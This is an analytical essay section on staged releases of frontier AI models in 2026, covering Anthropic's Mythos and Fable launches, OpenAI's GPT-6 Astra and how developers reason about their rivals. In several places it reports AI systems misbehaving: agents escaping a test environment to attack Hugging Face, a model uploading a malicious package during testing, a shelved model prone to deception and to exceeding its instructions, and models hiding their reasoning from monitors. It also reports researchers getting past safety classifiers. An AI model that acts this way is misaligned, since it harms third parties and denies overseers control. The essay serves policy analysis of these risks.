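In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the full-strength model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The aim was to let them repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

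Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to offer models of the same class eventually. It said it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous model. Nine days later it released that model, Opus 4.7, with safeguards that detected and blocked high-risk cybersecurity requests. Anthropic also said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities. It is unclear from this wording how much of the gap between the two models came from those efforts and how much from Opus 4.7 being less capable in general.

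The release of Opus 4.7 is a clear case of a developer using a weaker version to learn how to release a stronger one. Anyone who got past its safeguards would reach a model that could do less damage than the stronger one. But the trial probably makes the safeguards look better than they are, because attackers have less reason to work at unlocking a weaker model.

Anthropic may have had other reasons for holding Mythos Preview back. Users had complained for weeks that the previous model, Opus 4.6, was getting worse. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, some suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power for Mythos. Anthropic denied making any changes to move computing to other projects. Mythos Preview was also expensive. Once partners had used up their free credits, it would cost them five times as much as Opus 4.7. It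 might have had few ordinary customers at that price, and if so, Anthropic gave up less by withholding it than it seems.

### The strongest model for everyone, with exceptions

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that partners in the restricted release had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the slow part of the work was now checking, disclosing and patching them. Anthropic therefore planned to shift its help towards repairs, and it invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

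In the same announcement, Anthropic said the public would have to wait because a general release needed very strong safeguards, which it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Anthropic did not explain the change in the launch announcement. It may have finished the decisive tests that week, or its earlier statement may already have been out of date.

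Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners with some safeguards lifted. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older, less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

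The result combines two kinds of weaker version. A less capable model handles the public's requests that worry Anthropic most, and the strongest model handles the rest. The protection depends on the classifiers telling these requests apart, because the strongest model receives any dangerous request they miss.

Anthropic tested the classifiers before the launch by offering outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The outsiders found none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thought it probably couldn't rule out such tricks, so it set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well and aimed to make any successful trick slow and expensive.

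Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after Project Glasswing began. That is shorter than the 12 to 24 weeks of exclusive access that worked best in *The Oracle's Gambit*, but the comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because the partners kept their advantage after the public launch. As long as the classifiers worked, attackers using Fable 5 couldn't get its full cyber ability.

The contribution of the trial with Opus 4.7 is less clear. Anthropic credited Fable 5's safeguards to several months of improvements, and later disclosed that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. It did not name any improvement that came from watching people use Opus 4.7. The extra staff might have made the same improvements without a public trial.

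The sequence also resembles the risk compensation described earlier. In April, Anthropic judged its strongest model too dangerous for the public and offered a weaker one. It released the strongest model once better safeguards had made doing so less dangerous. The safety work changed which version the public got, as Stafford and colleagues would expect, but the total risk didn't necessarily go up, since the safeguards may have removed more danger than the wider release added.

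### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

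Anthropic thought the order was a mistake, and argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Its tests later showed that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had bypassed the safeguards without gaining access to any dangerous capability. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day.

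Most of this is Anthropic's version of events, and the government's letter included no details of its concern. Even so, the episode gives some support to Patel's argument that releasing a model reveals problems that private testing misses. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch, and this gap remained. The support is limited because professional researchers found the gap, and Anthropic could have asked them to look for it before giving the model to everybody else.

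Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model runs on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. OpenAI could not have done the same with GPT-2, since people could download it and keep it. A release that the developer can reverse is a less risky experiment, as long as any harm is slow enough for somebody to notice and stop it.

### Harm from models the public couldn't use

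Limits on users did not prevent the most serious incidents of the summer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. During a test, the model uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

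Both incidents happened during testing, when the models did things their testers had not intended. Giving fewer customers access couldn't have prevented either incident, because no customer was involved. A less capable model would have been less likely to get so far. A developer that keeps its strongest model to itself prevents malicious users from misusing it, but the model can still take harmful actions that the developer didn't intend.

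The incidents also support the assumption in the main version of Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that danger comes from a firm's most capable system, whether or not it has been released. They don't show that all the danger arises this way. Misuse by outsiders, the main reason for Project Glasswing, depends heavily on release.

### OpenAI releases one model and cancels the next

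In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that OpenAI already gave only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners unrestricted access to models with strong cyber abilities.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it to businesses first so that they could fix vulnerabilities. The first users were customers in a programme called Daybreak, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to offer the model to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". A few days might be enough to scan a company's software for flaws, but hardly enough to fix them and get customers to install the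 fixes.

GPT-6 Astra is also the best public evidence of when a rival caught up. OpenAI, which released it about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models in the Mythos class within six to twelve months. At least one such model was out three months later, and OpenAI may have had the ability in-house for some time before that.

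How close the two companies were in cybersecurity is less certain. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores on another test, CyScenarioBench, of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. But the two models attempted different tasks on that test, so the gap is weak evidence of how their abilities compare.

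Comparisons between Anthropic's own models are more reliable. Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 to the public in September. Stafford and colleagues expect one year's strongest version to become the next year's weaker version, and in this case the change took only months. They also expect developers to understand the technology better by then, but Anthropic still needed safeguards on Opus 5.5. In October it set up three tiers of access that let security teams apply to use Opus 5.5 and other models with fewer restrictions.

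The restricted release of Mythos may have led OpenAI to move faster. Semafor described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative, and Constellation Research wrote that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals and wanted to recover from the embarrassment of the Hugging Face attack. These are reporters' interpretations of a competitive market, and they don't establish whether OpenAI would have moved more slowly if Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview secret.

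Four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had done badly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models and was more inclined to go beyond its instructions to complete a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

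This case is the closest to the choice in Stafford and colleagues' model. OpenAI had a newer version and an older one it understood better, and it sold the older one. Vetting users would have helped little, because the problem was how the AI behaved.

The older version was not fully understood either. Six days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI also cited limits on monitoring and signs that the AI could tell when it was being evaluated. In terms of the formal model, OpenAI had good reason to think that δ1 was smaller than δ0, but did not know how small δ1 was.

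Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but objects to a private company making it. That objection is stronger in a race, because OpenAI's standard depends on how much it minds losing. A company that minded more, or had less money, might have set a lower standard.

### Should the best models stay inside?

By November, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether their best models should ever be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who described internal models far more powerful than anything on sale. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. One reason for the concern was that the most advanced models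 sometimes hid their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. After the events of July, neither company could easily have claimed otherwise. But a model that hides its reasoning is also a poor candidate for public release, so Anthropic's reply supports controlling internal models better rather than selling them.

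On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down. News reports described the decision differently because it combined several measures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported a delay in training, whatever the headline suggests. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, separates the measures:

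- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model, the first large stage of training, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved.
- It limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had tested that model further.

The first measure is what Stafford and colleagues call waiting. The second limits exposure to outside users while existing models, including Fable 5.2, stay on sale. Only the third deals directly with a finished model that might do harm inside the company, and it applies to a single model.

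Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was using the time to improve its security and alignment work, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to those areas from the teams that build its models. It continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. He said he could also extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

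### Rules that loosen when a rival goes first

Some companies' safety rules take rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

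Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was broader, making the company's adoption of its measures depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. Developers often revise these documents, so the clauses are better evidence of how the companies reason about rivals than of their current commitments.

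The reasoning matches the model from the earlier sections, where a racer in a tied race does best to deploy the strongest version if its rival does. A company that adopts a clause allowing it to relax its rules in that situation tells everyone in advance that it will.

Such a clause could help keep a race safe because, like the threats discussed earlier, it gives rivals less to gain by releasing first. But it could also make things worse. If two companies each treat the other's release as something they can't change, both can relax their safeguards, and each can say it added little to the danger.

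Much depends on what triggers the clause. OpenAI's applies only after a rival has actually released a model, which everyone can see. Anthropic's could apply when a rival was merely about to pass the threshold, so Anthropic would have to guess at the rival's progress, much as American planners guessed, wrongly, about Soviet missiles. Neither clause protects against a rival that uses a dangerous model internally and releases nothing.

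### Testing the theory on these cases

Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have launched GPT-6 Astra sooner, later or on the same day if Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Anthropic's restricted period lasted nine weeks, while OpenAI planned only days. This would fit with competition shortening each successive delay, but OpenAI may also have had better safeguards ready by September or thought that its businesses needed less time. One sequence of events involving two companies isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

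The companies' motives are just as hard to separate. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slower progress in September. A leader can gain from a rule that slows everybody down. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Karpf and Amodei may both be right, since the same decision can serve the mission at one time and the share price at another.

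Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when it announced its delay on 30 November. If investors reward caution, holding back costs a developer less than it does in race models. One day's trading is weak evidence that they do, particularly after a weekend of rumours, unconfirmed by the company, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain by profit, because the company gave up a launch planned for only weeks later, although a model that deceives its users would also have been bad for business.

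The models' main prediction is about the chance of catastrophe, and the absence of one so far is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose the releases of GPT-2, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra each carried the same independent risk of catastrophe. Even if that risk had been 45%, there would have been about a 5% chance of all five passing without one. Ruling out a 5% risk by the same standard would take 59 releases in a row without a catastrophe. Nobody seriously thinks that releasing GPT-2 carried a 45% risk, but that judgment is based on knowing what GPT-2 could do, not on the absence of a catastrophe.

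Smaller failures are common enough to count. For both weaker and stronger versions of a model, developers could record how often people get past its safeguards, how often it exceeds its instructions and how serious each case is. Anthropic has proposed part of this, a common scale for jailbreaks that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score each jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it. If companies published these scores for every version, researchers could begin to estimate how much safer a weaker version is without waiting for a disaster. The estimate would still leave out the failures that matter most in a race, which happen only when a model is strong enough to hide them.
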